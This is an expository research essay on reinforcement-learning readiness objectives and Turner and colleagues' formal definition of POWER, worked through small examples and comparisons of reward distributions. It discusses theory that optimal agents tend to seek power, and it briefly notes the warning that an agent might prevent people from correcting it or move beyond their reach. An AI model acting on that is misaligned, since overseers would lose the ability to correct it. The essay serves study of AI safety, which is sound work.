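# Preparing an agent for an unknown reward, and whether that amounts to seeking power

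## Unknown rewards and the definition of power as average optimal value

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to act by collecting a numerical score called reward. A warehouse robot, for example, might get a point for every parcel it delivers. Designers usually choose the reward first and then train the agent on it. Some methods instead train the agent, or have it move somewhere useful, before anyone has chosen a reward, in the hope that it will do well once the reward is chosen. Any objective that prepares an agent in this way is a readiness objective.

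A similar idea arose separately in research on the risks of AI. Writers such as Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued informally, without defining "power" exactly, that agents with very different goals would all find it useful to gain power, for example by acquiring resources or avoiding being switched off. *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defined power as the ability to achieve goals in general, and measured it by how well an agent could do from a given starting point, on average, over many possible rewards. This sounds a lot like readiness for an unknown reward, but whether the two are the same depends on what is averaged and over which rewards.

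### Environments, policies and occupancy

The standard model of an agent's environment is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states and actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A complete Markov decision process also has a reward function R, which assigns a number to every state. Removing R leaves an environment without rewards. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with a version of the video game Pac-Man that keeps the maze, the ghosts and the controls but has no scoring.

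The discount rate γ determines how much an agent values future rewards. A reward one step ahead is multiplied by γ, a reward two steps ahead by γ², and so on. When γ is near 0, the agent cares about little beyond the next step, and it becomes more patient as γ approaches 1.

A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. Once the agent has a policy and a starting state, the environment determines how often it will visit each state, and the discounted share of its time that it spends in a state is the policy's occupancy of that state. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent passes through one state, then a second, then stays in a third forever. The discounted visits are 1, 0.9 and 8.1, which add up to 10, so the occupancies are 10%, 9% and 81%. To get the expected return, multiply each state's occupancy by its reward and add up over the states. (This gives the return per unit of discounted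 time. Turner and colleagues work with the undivided visit totals, which are larger by the constant factor 1/(1 − γ). The optimal values below use their scale.)

Occupancy does not depend on reward. The full list of occupancies that an agent can bring about from a state describes everything it could do from there, and this list can be defined before anyone chooses a reward function. A reward function then gives each occupancy on the list an expected return. The highest of these returns is the optimal value of the state for that reward function, written V*(s) for a state s, or V*_R(s) where the reward function R needs to be specified.

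### From optimal value to POWER

If nobody knows R yet, V* has no definite value. What one can do is write down a probability distribution over reward functions, D, also called a reward prior. One common choice gives every state its own reward, drawn independently and evenly from the numbers between 0 and 1. D could also put all its weight on a single reward function, or on a handful of likely tasks. The average optimal value of a state is then

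average optimal value of s = the mean, over reward functions R drawn from D, of V*_R(s).

To compute average optimal value, one first finds the best policy for each reward function and then averages their scores. The result describes an agent that sees its reward before it acts. An agent that had to commit to one policy before seeing its reward would instead average the rewards first and then pick the policy that does best on that average. The resulting value is never larger than the average optimal value and is often smaller.

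Turner and colleagues give an example in which an agent should maximize average optimal value. The agent can get from any state to any other. From time to time it receives a task drawn from a distribution D, and between tasks it has as much downtime as it needs. To get the most reward over time, it should use the downtime to move to the state with the highest average optimal value and wait there, much as a taxi driver might park where the next call will probably be easy to reach. In this example, being prepared is the same as having power in the formal sense. But the example conveniently assumes that the agent knows D, loses nothing while it waits, and learns its task before it has to act on it.

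Average optimal value has two defects as a measure of power, and the definition of POWER (Turner and colleagues' term, which they set in capitals to keep it apart from the everyday word) repairs both. One is that V* includes the reward of the state in which the agent already stands. The agent can do nothing about being there, so that reward reflects no control over the future, and the definition subtracts it. The other is that the sum of future rewards grows without limit as γ approaches 1. After the subtraction, the remaining rewards carry weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). Dividing by that total turns the sum into a weighted average:

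POWER of s = (1 − γ)/γ × the mean, over R drawn from D, of [V*_R(s) − R(s)].

So POWER is on the same scale as the rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, POWER does too, and it can be read as the average reward per step that a well-informed agent could expect from here on. With independent, identically distributed rewards, a state from which only one future is possible has POWER equal to the mean reward, and no state has less. POWER is highest in a state from which the agent can reach every state in a single step and stay there, where it equals the expected value of the highest reward in any state.

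As long as D gives every state the same average reward, subtracting R(s) lowers every state's average by the same amount, so POWER ranks states exactly as average optimal value does. With other distributions the two can disagree. Suppose γ = 1/2, state x has reward 1 and leads only to a dead end with reward 0 at every step, and state y has reward 0 and leads only to a dead end with reward 1/2 at every step. The optimal value of x is 1 and that of y is 1/2, but the POWER of x is 0 and that of y is 1/2, because POWER leaves out the reward of the current state.

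Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use an older term, "attainable utility", for the optimal value of a given reward function, so average optimal value is mean attainable utility. To prevent collateral damage, their agent pursues a main task but pays a penalty whenever an action changes its attainable utility for a set of other reward functions, compared with doing nothing. Even when those other reward functions were random, the agent learned in small grid worlds to reach its goal without pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner. Turner told the podcast AXRP (2021) that he had been thinking of an agent that might be unaware of the goal it was eventually supposed to pursue and would still succeed, which is a problem of readiness. However, the penalty applies to gains in attainable utility as well as losses, so it keeps the agent's abilities roughly steady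 rather than increasing them.

### The fork

A very small environment can show how these definitions behave and how other objectives compare with them. From a starting state, an agent can take one of two branches. The single branch leads to one end state, a. The triple branch leads to a point where the agent can choose among three end states, b, c and d. Once the agent reaches an end state, it stays there. Each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

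At the head of the single branch, the agent has no choices left and collects the reward of state a at every step from the next one onwards. POWER leaves out the reward of the present state and rescales the rest, so here it equals the average reward of a, which is 1/2. At the head of the triple branch, the agent has seen the rewards and goes to whichever of b, c and d has the highest. The chance that all three rewards fall below x is x³, so the average of the largest is 1 − 1/4 = 3/4. (For n end states the same calculation gives n/(n + 1), so each extra option adds less than the one before.) Both values hold for every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1, because from either state the agent is in a single end state at every later step.

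| Where the agent stands | End states still open | POWER |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start, very patient agent | a, b, c, d | close to 4/5 |
| Head of the single branch | a | 1/2 |
| Head of the triple branch | b, c, d | 3/4 |
| Any end state | only itself | 1/2 |

The agent's patience does matter at the starting state. A very patient agent cares only about where it ends up, and it can choose among four end states, so its power is 4/5, the expected maximum of four draws. A very impatient agent cares only about the next step, where it can choose between the first states of the two branches, so its power is 2/3, the expected maximum of two draws.

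Delay also lowers POWER. If the agent has to pass through one empty waiting step before it reaches the triple choice, its POWER falls from 3/4 to 1/2 + γ/4, because part of its future now goes to a step it can't control. Turner and colleagues compare such a state with one that offers an immediate choice between only two end states, whose POWER is 2/3. The state with three delayed options has more POWER only if γ is above 2/3. Saying that POWER counts options is therefore slightly misleading, because it discounts delayed options and how much each option adds depends on D.

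It also depends on D in a stronger way, because a distribution that put all the reward on a would make the single branch the more powerful one.

### Having power and seeking it

POWER is a property of a state, given an environment, a discount rate and a reward distribution. An agent can have a lot of it by luck, for example because somebody switched it on at the start of the triple branch, but seeking power depends on what the agent does. In Turner and colleagues' definition, one action seeks more POWER than another available action if the states it might lead to next have more POWER on average, weighted by their probability. In the fork, going to the triple branch is the power-seeking action, because it leads to a POWER of 3/4, while going to the single branch leads to 1/2. If the path were slippery and the agent slid onto the single branch half the time, trying for the triple branch would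 still be power-seeking, because the expected POWER would be 5/8.

Whether an action is power-seeking depends on how much POWER it leaves the agent compared with the other available actions, not compared with the agent's present state. A patient agent's POWER falls from about 4/5 to 3/4 when it enters the triple branch, and to 1/2 when it then settles in b. Entering the triple branch is still power-seeking, because the only alternative would have reduced its POWER more.

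The word "seek" doesn't imply a motive here either. An agent that wants the reward at c will enter the triple branch to get there, and the action counts as power-seeking whether or not the agent considers b and d. A second agent might enter the same branch because it has no reward yet and wants to keep its choices open. Both actions are equally power-seeking by this definition, but the agents would act differently in another environment. If c were at the end of the single branch, the first agent would go there, while the second would still take the branch with three ends.

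In everyday use, "power" also suggests power over other people, which the formal definition leaves out. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) makes this point in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* to argue against inferring a forecast of catastrophe from the definition. An agent has more power in this sense when it is in a better expected position to reach its goals, whatever they are, and an agent whose goal is to save the whales or drink green tea can want that as much as any other. Thorstad is right about the definition, and Turner and colleagues concede much of his point when they write that they do not yet formally understand when POWER-seeking policies tend to disempower other agents. The fork contains no other agents, so its numbers can't help answer that question. Where agents compete for the same resources, high POWER for one may well leave another worse off, but that would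 be a property of the environment, and someone would have to show it.

### When a readiness objective amounts to maximizing power

With the definitions in place, the question about any readiness objective can be an exact one. The objective amounts to maximizing power if it ranks states, or the actions that lead to them, in the same order as average optimal value does for some stated reward distribution. The numbers themselves needn't agree. An objective that scored every state at the square of its average optimal value would pass, given positive values, because squaring keeps the order. (Where states differ in their average reward, POWER may give another order, as with x and y above, and one has to say which of the two is meant.)

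The test requires a stated reward distribution because it would be far too easy to pass if one could pick D after seeing how the objective ranks the options. In the fork, either order of the two branches is right for some D. The single branch ranks higher if D concentrates the rewards on a, and lower if D spreads them evenly. Turner and colleagues raise the same problem in their own work, noting that sufficiently tailored distributions could make nearly any part of an environment look generally worth reaching. So a match is informative only when D comes from the method itself or when there are independent reasons to expect rewards of that kind.

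The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) defines power without averaging over rewards in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, so his definitions don't require a choice of D. In the simplest one, a position confers more power than another if it makes available every probability distribution over outcomes that the other does, and at least one more. This definition can't rank the two branches of the fork, because only the single branch offers a and only the triple branch offers b. Tarsney also has a looser definition, which allows outcomes to be relabelled. If a and b swap names, what the single branch offers becomes part of what the triple branch offers, so the triple branch confers more power. Even this definition leaves many pairs of positions unranked. Average optimal value ranks every pair, but it requires somebody to say which rewards are likely. That requirement seems acceptable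 for comparing training objectives, since an objective has to score whatever states the agent reaches.

POWER also assumes a perfect agent. For every reward function, it uses the best policy that exists, whether or not the agent could find it. Turner and colleagues admit that this can give odd results. For example, there is a policy under which you buy the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say that you have the power to win the lottery. They propose instead to take the policy that the agent would actually come up with for each reward function, and to average what those policies earn.

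The fork illustrates this difference. Suppose an untrained agent starts at the head of the triple branch. If it picks an end state at random whatever the reward, it averages 1/2, no better than on the single branch. Once it has learned how to reach b and c, but not d, it can average 2/3, and when it has learned all three routes it gets the full 3/4. The agent is better prepared, though its position hasn't changed. Much of what people call pretraining likewise improves the agent's response to each possible reward without changing its position. "Maximizing power" can therefore mean either choosing where to be or improving what one can do from there. It is important to check which of these a pretraining method's objective measures, because only choosing where to be involves power-seeking actions in the sense defined above.

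Even if an objective matched average optimal value, that would also not tell us how the agent behaves later, when it has a task. Turner and colleagues' theorems are about agents that already have their reward, and they describe what optimal policies do for most reward functions.

The objectives worth putting to this test measure different things. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, describes a game in which an agent must act for a while before a human tells it the objective, and solves the game by maximizing the agent's expected performance over a range of plausible objectives. Another approach adds to the agent's ordinary reward a bonus for remaining able to carry out possible future tasks. Zero-shot reinforcement learning aims at an agent that can act on a newly described reward without further learning, and *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning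 Loss Directly* (2025) measures such an agent by its expected performance over a distribution of later tasks. Methods based on mutual information pretrain an agent without task rewards, teaching it skills that carry as much information as possible about the states it will end up in. Empowerment is the upper limit of such information, the most that an agent's choices from a given state could carry about its future state. Worst-case methods try to keep regret small even for the reward that suits the agent least. Regret is the gap between the best attainable return for a reward and the return the agent gets.

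## An agent that must act before it learns its reward

In the simplest readiness problem, an agent acts for T steps without receiving any reward. It then learns its reward function R, drawn from a distribution D that it knew from the start, and acts optimally for R from then on. Average optimal value is exactly the right objective for the agent to maximize during the first T steps.

### The best early policy

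The agent is in some state s_T when its reward function R is announced. Because the environment is Markov, the agent's highest expected return from then on is V*_R(s_T), regardless of how it reached s_T. Discounted back to the start, T steps earlier, this return is worth γ^T × V*_R(s_T).

When the agent chooses its early policy it doesn't know R, and in a random environment it may not know where it will end up either. It has to average over both:

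expected return = γ^T × the mean, over s_T and R, of V*_R(s_T).

The early actions have no effect on which R comes up, so R follows the same distribution D whichever state the agent has reached. One can therefore hold s_T fixed and average over R first. That gives the average optimal value of s_T, which leaves

expected return = γ^T × the mean, over s_T, of the average optimal value of s_T.

The factor γ^T is the same for every early policy, so the best early policy is the one that maximizes the expected average optimal value of the state at step T. This argument assumes only that the agent maximizes the reward it will collect later, with no separate preference for power.

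In the fork, if the announcement comes after one move, the agent is at the head of one of the two branches. It should have chosen the triple branch, where its POWER is 3/4 rather than 1/2. If the announcement comes after two moves, the agent is already stuck in an end state, so b is no better than a and every early policy ties. The value of an early policy therefore depends on how much power the agent still has when the reward arrives. If the agent could pause at the head of the triple branch until the announcement, that branch would keep its advantage however long the wait.

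The earlier example of an agent with downtime between tasks rests on this reasoning. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) give the example in version 5 of their paper on power, by then titled *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, directly after defining average optimal value. In their example, the downtime has a fixed length, and the agent can reach any state within that time with probability 1.

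The downtime is long enough for the agent to reach the best waiting place from wherever the last task ended, so it can carry out each task without considering where it will finish. V* adds up discounted rewards forever, but each task must end before the next begins. The two match if each task ends with probability 1 − γ after every step, because the expected total of the undiscounted rewards then equals the discounted sum. If every task lasted exactly ten steps, the agent should instead average the best ten-step returns, which could favor a different state.

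Some robots already plan in this way. *Anticipatory Planning* (Dhakal, Talukder and Stein, 2023) describes a household robot that has no current task but knows how likely various tasks are. In a step called preparation, the robot looks for the arrangement of its surroundings that gives the lowest expected cost for the next task. Cost is negative reward, so this arrangement has the highest average optimal value, and D is the list of tasks with their probabilities. Computing all those costs would take too long, so a neural network estimates them. In a simulated world of movable blocks, with 20 to 25 possible tasks in each environment, preparation reduced overall cost by 11%.

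*Anticipatory Planning for Performant Long-Lived Robot in Large-Scale Home-Like Environments* (Talukder, Arnob and Stein, 2024) found much larger reductions in simulated homes and a restaurant. When a planner that ignores future tasks started from prepared surroundings, its average cost per task fell from 260 to 156 in the homes and from 1,139 to 728 in the restaurant. In both settings, readiness coincides with average optimal value for a reward distribution that comes from the robot's job and was not picked after the fact.

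### When average optimal value and POWER agree

The derivation produces average optimal value rather than POWER, and the two are not quite interchangeable. If m(s) is the mean reward of state s under D, rearranging the definition of POWER gives

average optimal value of s = m(s) + γ/(1 − γ) × POWER of s.

If two states have the same mean reward, the first term cancels when they are compared, so the two measures rank them the same way at every discount rate between 0 and 1. Every pair of states meets this condition in version 5 of the power paper, where rewards are always independent and identically distributed across states.

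When two states have different mean rewards, POWER and average optimal value still rank them the same way if the state with the higher mean reward also has more POWER. Otherwise they may disagree, because a state with less POWER can make up for it with a higher reward of its own. This gets harder as γ/(1 − γ) grows, and that factor is 1 at γ = 1/2, 9 at γ = 0.9 and 99 at γ = 0.99. For example, the earlier state x has reward 1 and then nothing, while y has reward 0 and then 1/2 at every step. POWER ranks y higher at every discount rate, but average optimal value ranks x higher until γ reaches 2/3, and y higher after that.

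When an agent learns its reward function only after a delay, average optimal value is the correct measure as long as the agent collects the reward of the state it is in when it learns this. POWER alone would be enough if that reward didn't count, or if the average reward were the same in every state.

### The value of learning the reward

An agent at the head of the triple branch that never learns R has to pick an end state blindly, and can expect 1/2 per step. If it learns R before choosing, it can expect 3/4. The difference of 1/4 is the value of learning the reward: the average reward from choosing the best end state for each R, minus the highest average reward of any one end state. This value is zero on the single branch, where the agent has no decision left to improve. It can't be negative, because an informed agent can ignore what it knows.

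When rewards are independent and identically distributed, an uninformed agent expects the mean reward per step whatever it does. POWER is then the mean reward plus the value of learning the reward, so the most powerful states are those where learning it is most valuable. This isn't true of other distributions. State y leads to a single future with a reward of 1/2, so an agent there has some POWER but gains nothing from learning the reward.

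The size of the gap depends on how the rewards vary as well as on the number of options. *The Value of Reward Lookahead in Reinforcement Learning* (Merlis, Baudry and Perchet, 2024) compares an agent that knows only the distribution of rewards with one that sees the actual rewards in advance. For fixed expected rewards, the informed agent's advantage is largest when the rewards are what the paper calls long shots, very high rewards with very low probabilities. The triple branch shows why. In each row below, every end state has a mean reward of 1/2.

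| Reward of each end state, drawn independently | Expected reward per step, uninformed | Expected reward per step, informed | Value of learning the reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0 or 1, equally likely | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.375 |
| 5 with chance 1/10, otherwise 0 | 0.5 | 1.355 | 0.855 |
| Ever rarer and larger (limit) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

If good rewards are rare, there is seldom more than one at a time, and an informed agent can always reach it. As they become rarer, its expected return approaches the sum of the expected rewards of all three end states. Merlis and colleagues prove that no reward distribution with the same expected rewards can give the informed agent more. They also show that, with S states, A actions and H steps, an uninformed agent's return can fall to roughly 1/(S × A × H) of the informed agent's, but no lower. Environments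 close to this worst case include trees with unlikely but large rewards at the tips. New rewards appear at every step and the agent can wait at the root, so the informed agent gains from knowing when to set off as well as where to go.

### When the assumptions fail

The derivation above relies on several assumptions:

- The agent eventually learns its reward function, in full.
- The steps before the announcement carry no reward.
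- The agent's behavior affects neither the choice of reward function nor the date of the announcement.
- The agent plays optimally once it knows its reward.
- The agent begins its task from the state it had reached.

If the announcement never comes, the agent follows the same policy whatever R is, so its occupancies don't vary with R. Its average return is then the sum, over states, of each state's occupancy times its mean reward, so the agent can only optimize the mean reward. In the fork, every end state has a mean reward of 1/2, so the branches tie. Keeping three options open doesn't help the agent because it never learns which is best. An agent that learns only part of its reward falls somewhere between this case and the original one.

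When early steps do carry reward, the agent may have to give up some readiness to earn it. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, study a game in which a human knows the true reward function and announces it at a random step t. The agent earns the true reward from the beginning, although it can't see it until then. They prove that the value of an early policy, per unit of discounted time, is the mean over t and over the states visited of

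(1 − γ) × [m(s_0) + γ m(s_1) + … + γ^t m(s_t)] + γ^(t+1) × POWER of s_t.

The first part is the reward the agent can expect up to and including the announcement, and the second is its ability to do well afterwards. If mean reward is the same in every state, only the second part can differ between policies, which gives the original result again. If POWER is the same in every state and the agent can't influence the announcement's date, only the first part matters.

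To see the trade-off in the fork, suppose that the announcement comes after one move and that the head of the single branch has a higher average reward than the head of the triple branch. The agent should take the single branch if the difference is greater than γ/(4(1 − γ)). For γ = 1/2 this threshold is 1/4, which the difference could well exceed. For γ = 0.9 it is 2.25, which the difference cannot reach because rewards lie between 0 and 1.

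Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli also consider a constant chance p that the announcement comes at each step. They recommend this model for designers who know only the average waiting time, since it assumes the least beyond that average. It also makes planning easier, because the best early action depends on where the agent is and not on how long it has waited. The agent can treat the waiting period as an ordinary decision problem with discount rate (1 − p)γ, in which each state pays (1 − p) times its mean reward plus p times its average optimal value. Substituting the formula from before simplifies this payment to

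m(s) + p × γ/(1 − γ) × POWER of s.

With γ = 0.9 and p = 0.1, POWER has a weight of 0.9. An agent choosing between two places to wait would give up as much as 0.225 of mean reward per step to wait where POWER is 1/4 higher. If the announcement were ten times less likely at each step, the agent would give up only a tenth as much. The objective used to prepare the robots leaves out this tradeoff because it includes no penalty for the work of preparing.

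The same researchers tested how well the conservative agent from 2019, which is penalized for changing its attainable utility, copes with a late change of reward. They placed it in two small grid worlds and switched the reward after 10 of 20 steps. For 1,000 random reward functions, they compared its total score with that of an agent that had simply pursued its first goal. In the world with the crate, the conservative agent did better for 78% of the reward functions. In the other world, where the agent should avoid bumping into a pacing human, it did better for only 49%, and the average difference was small. A variant that was penalized for gains in attainable utility and rewarded for losses behaved identically before the switch, so the advantage in the crate world didn't come from an incentive to gain POWER.

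The derivation averages over R first, and this step fails if D depends on what the agent does. Suppose that whoever sets the tasks in the fork can see where the agent is, and always asks for a, with reward 1, when the agent is on the single branch. On the triple branch the rewards remain uniform. The single branch is now worth 1 per step and the triple branch 3/4, so the agent should give up its options in exchange for a guaranteed easy task. It is still maximizing an average of optimal values, but the distribution now depends on the state, so no single D describes its behavior.

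The agent may also be able to affect the date it learns its reward. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli warn that an agent might stop people from correcting it, or go so far away that they can't easily reach it. If the agent can ask about its reward, this influence can also be useful. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) gives the example of a household robot that shouldn't have to learn how its owners want the walls painted before it bakes a cake. The robot should start on its plans and pause for more information when an action would destroy options. In the fork, the agent should walk to the head of the triple branch and ask there. An answer is worth up to 1/4 per remaining step, so the agent should be willing to give up any smaller amount of reward to get one.

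An agent may also expect a new reward and have no reason to prepare for it. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) describes an agent that receives a compensating reward when its reward function changes. This compensation equals the difference between what the agent could still have earned under the old reward and what it will earn under the new one. The agent therefore neither gains nor loses from the change, and until the change happens, its best policy is the best one for the old reward. If the old reward favors a, the agent goes to a, even if it knows the new one will probably favor d. So an uncertain future reward leads to preparation only if the agent's present objective includes that reward.

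If the agent won't play optimally later, the derivation still works with V*_R replaced by the return the agent will actually get, as in the adjusted version of POWER for imperfect agents. The robot planners come close to this version. Dhakal and colleagues estimated costs from optimal plans. Talukder and colleagues used a faster search that doesn't guarantee an optimal plan, so their robot judges an arrangement by plans it would actually find.

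Finally, the agent has to start the task from the state it is in when it learns its reward. If it is first moved back to a fixed starting state, s_T drops out of the calculation and all early policies tie, except for anything the agent has learned along the way. The state may also carry over many times, from each task to the next, without enough downtime in between to tidy up. The agent then has to prepare while it works. The robots in these studies do this by minimizing the cost of the current task plus the expected cost of one further task. Asked for water, for example, a robot might clean and fill a jar instead of bringing a cup, because a later task may need the clean jar. When the robots did no preparation beforehand, this method reduced costs by about 5% in the simulated homes and by 31.5% in the restaurant.

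In a shared space, what one robot leaves behind also affects how ready the others are. *Courteous Anticipation* (Talukder, Phillips and Stein, 2026) simulates a restaurant in which only one of three robots can wash dishes, so a dirty bowl that robot leaves on the counter holds up the other two. The paper compares robots that consider only their own next task with robots that add up the expected costs for everyone. The considerate robots' total cost was 6.7% lower than that of the self-interested robots and 20.5% lower than that of robots that ignored the future, which implies that self-interested preparation reduced the total by about 15%. In this restaurant, then, a robot that improved its own position usually helped the group as well, but it missed savings it could have found by counting the others' tasks.

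## How the choice of reward distribution changes which states count as powerful

For the household robots, the reward distribution could come from a list of likely jobs. Often there is no such list, and whoever measures an agent's power has to choose a distribution. In the fork, either branch can have more power depending on this choice, and one fairly natural choice gives them equal power.

### The fork under different distributions

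POWER at the head of the single branch is the mean reward of a, and at the head of the triple branch it is the mean of the highest reward among b, c and d. The table gives both values for six distributions. The two heads have the same mean reward under each distribution, so average optimal value ranks them in the same order as POWER.

| Reward distribution | Single branch | Triple branch | More POWER |
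| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent and uniform between 0 and 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 | Triple |
| Reward 1 at one of the four end states, each equally likely | 1/4 | 3/4 | Triple |
| b, c and d always share one uniform reward; a has its own | 1/2 | 1/2 | Tie |
| Independent and uniform, with 0.3 added at a | 0.8 | 0.75 | Single |
| Known in advance: 1 at a, 0 elsewhere | 1 | 0 | Single |
| Known in advance: 1 at b, 0 elsewhere | 0 | 1 | Triple |

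In all six rows, the triple branch has more POWER whenever the value of learning the reward there exceeds a's lead in mean reward over the best of b, c and d. Learning the reward always has zero value on the single branch. With independent uniform rewards, its value on the triple branch is 1/4 and a has no lead, so the triple branch has more POWER. Adding 0.3 at a gives it a lead of 0.3, which is slightly more than 1/4, so the single branch has more. If the reward is already known, only a's lead matters.

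The tie arises without any special treatment of a. Suppose b, c and d are three parking spaces outside the same shop. A future task may or may not make the shop worth visiting, but it will never give the agent a reason to prefer one space to another, so the three options are worth no more than one. In intermediate cases, where the three rewards coincide with probability q and are otherwise independent, the POWER of the triple branch is 3/4 − q/4. A bonus of 0.1 at a then gives the single branch more POWER when q is above 0.6.

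The single-goal distribution suits an agent that will be told to reach one particular place. Here POWER is the number of end states the agent can reach, divided by four, so a third option adds as much as a second, unlike with independent uniform rewards. The two distributions rank the branches of the fork the same way, but they can disagree when options arrive late. If the empty waiting step is put back before the triple choice and is never the goal, POWER at that step is 3γ/4, which is less than the single branch's 1/4 when γ is below 1/3. With independent uniform rewards, POWER at the waiting step was 1/2 + γ/4, so the delayed choice always stayed ahead.

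### Counting distributions instead of choosing one

Turner and colleagues knew that a tailored reward distribution can favor almost any state, so they looked for a statement about power that doesn't depend on the choice of distribution.

They take a distribution D and reassign its rewards to different states in every possible way. Each reassignment is a permutation of the states, and the set of distributions these permutations produce from D is called the orbit of D. They say one state has at least as much POWER as another for "most" distributions if, in every orbit, at least as many distributions give the first state strictly more POWER than the second as give it strictly less.

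Take the distribution that adds 0.3 at a. The fork has seven states (the start, the two branch heads and the four end states), so the bonus could go to any of seven places and the orbit has seven members. With the bonus at a, the single branch is ahead. With the bonus at b, c or d, the triple branch's POWER rises above 3/4, and with the bonus at the start or at a branch head, the comparison is 1/2 against 3/4. The count is six to one for the triple branch. (Average optimal value also includes the reward of the branch head itself. If γ is below 6/11, a bonus at the head of the single branch is enough to put that branch ahead, and the count is five to two.)

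The same reasoning works for a fully known reward function. If its seven values all differ, they can be assigned to the states in 5,040 ways. State a gets the highest of the four end-state rewards in a quarter of these, so the single branch is better in 1,260 and the triple branch in 3,780.

Proposition 6.6 of the power paper generalizes these counts. It compares the lists of discounted visits that the agent can bring about from two states, s and s′, leaving out any entry in the list for s′ that is not the unique best for some reward. If swapping the names of some pairs of states turns every remaining entry into one in the list for s, then s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most distributions, at every discount rate. In the fork, swapping a with b and the head of the single branch with the head of the triple branch turns the agent's only future on the single branch, going to a and staying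 there, into one of its three futures on the triple branch.

The proof pairs up distributions. For the fork it goes like this:

1. Suppose D gives the single branch more POWER. Then the mean reward of a is higher than the mean of the best reward among b, c and d, and so it is also higher than the mean reward of b.
2. Swap the rewards of a and b. The single branch now has POWER equal to the old mean of b.
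3. The triple branch now has POWER at least equal to the old mean of a, because the agent could always go to b. So the triple branch is ahead.
4. Two different distributions are still different after the same swap. Each distribution that favors the single branch therefore has its own partner that favors the triple branch, and the single branch can't be ahead in more than half of an orbit.

In the fork, swapping a with c or with d works just as well, so at least three members of the orbit favor the triple branch for each one that favors the single branch. Turner proves more generally in his dissertation that as the power at stake increases, a greater proportion of the possible settings lead to power-seeking.

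If rewards are independent and identically distributed, reassigning them among states leaves the distribution D unchanged, so the orbit contains only D. An inequality that holds for most members of the orbit therefore holds for D. This is why Turner and colleagues get an exact result in this case (their Lemma B.3), whatever distribution the states share. The orbit can also have only one member when rewards aren't independent. For example, if the agent's goal is equally likely to be any of the seven states, the orbit again contains only D, and the two branches have POWER 1/7 and 3/7.

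For other distributions, "most" refers to the number of members in an orbit, not their likelihood. Turner and colleagues say in a footnote that some members may be more likely than others to come up in practice, and later that designers usually try to specify a good reward. If a is the loading dock of a warehouse, tasks that reward the agent for being at a will be much more common than tasks that reward it for being in an arbitrary corner. The count of six to one doesn't account for this. I think the theorem is best treated as a default for someone who doesn't know which state is which.

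The proposition also doesn't cover many pairs of states. If the agent has to wait a step before it can choose among b, c and d, none of its futures is a copy of going straight to a, so the proposition doesn't apply. Turner and colleagues prove a version that ignores such delays for an agent so patient that only its final destination matters. In that version, the delayed choice among three states ranks higher for most distributions. Each result also compares only two states. Most distributions may rank x below y, and most may rank y below z, without most ranking all three in that order, because the two majorities needn't consist of the same distributions.

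### The same environment described differently

Giving every state its own reward requires first listing the states, and there is usually more than one reasonable list. Once the list is fixed, independent uniform rewards between 0 and 1 look like a neutral choice because they form the maximum-entropy distribution on that range, the one that assumes least about the rewards.

Suppose a is a room, and a more careful designer records which of three corners the agent stands in. The agent can choose its corner, and each corner gets its own independent uniform reward. The single branch then also offers the best of three draws, so both branches have POWER 3/4. With four corners, the single branch would have the higher POWER, 4/5, even though the room is the same. The corners should have separate rewards only if a future task could depend on which one the agent is in. Otherwise they should share one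 reward, and the POWER of the single branch is 1/2 again.

Splitting states also matters when the agent has no control over which version it gets. Suppose b, c and d each have a lamp that is on or off at random at every step, and the designer lists "lamp on" and "lamp off" as separate states with independent uniform rewards. Wherever the agent settles, it gets the average of two rewards. Averages vary less than single draws, so the expected value of the best of three is lower, and the POWER of the triple branch falls from 0.75 to 0.675.

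In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) avoid this second problem by making the rewards of smaller states more variable. They give each state a share of a reference distribution, and draw its reward from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance equal to 1 divided by that share. In their example there are two states with a share of 1/2 each, so each reward has variance 2. An agent that spends fractions p₁ and p₂ of its time in them has a return with variance 2p₁² + 2p₂². If we split each state into two halves, and divide the agent's time in each state equally between its halves, each half has a share of 1/4 and a reward with variance 4, and the variance of the return is still 2p₁² + 2p₂². If every reward had variance 1 instead, the split would halve the variance of the return.

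This repair works only if the agent's time divides in fixed proportions, as with the lamps. With the corners it makes matters worse. Give the four end states of the fork a share of 1/4 each, so that their rewards have a standard deviation of 2. The single branch has POWER 0 and the triple branch about 1.69. If a then becomes three corners with a share of 1/12 each, their rewards have a standard deviation of about 3.46, and an agent that can choose its corner has POWER of about 2.93 on the single branch. Corners need similar rewards, which smooth reward distributions provide and white noise, with its independent reward for every state, does not. (Unequal variances cause trouble of their own for empowerment, as Ji and colleagues also show.)

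POWER also depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying a reward function by a positive number never changes which policy is best for it, but it does change how much that function counts in the average, just as changing its probability would. Take the distribution with a single goal among the four end states, and let the goal give a reward of 4 instead of 1 whenever it is a. The POWER of the single branch rises from 1/4 to 1, above the triple branch's 3/4. A reward of 3 would produce a tie. So would keeping every goal's reward at 1 and making a the goal half the time, with b, c and d sharing the other half equally.

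One could put all reward functions on a common scale, for instance by giving the best end state a reward of 1 and the worst 0. With independent uniform rewards, this leaves the POWER of one branch at 1/2 and raises that of the other from 3/4 to 11/12. But it gives a task whose four end states are nearly equally good the same weight as one where the choice matters a great deal. Whether that is sensible depends on what the tasks are for.

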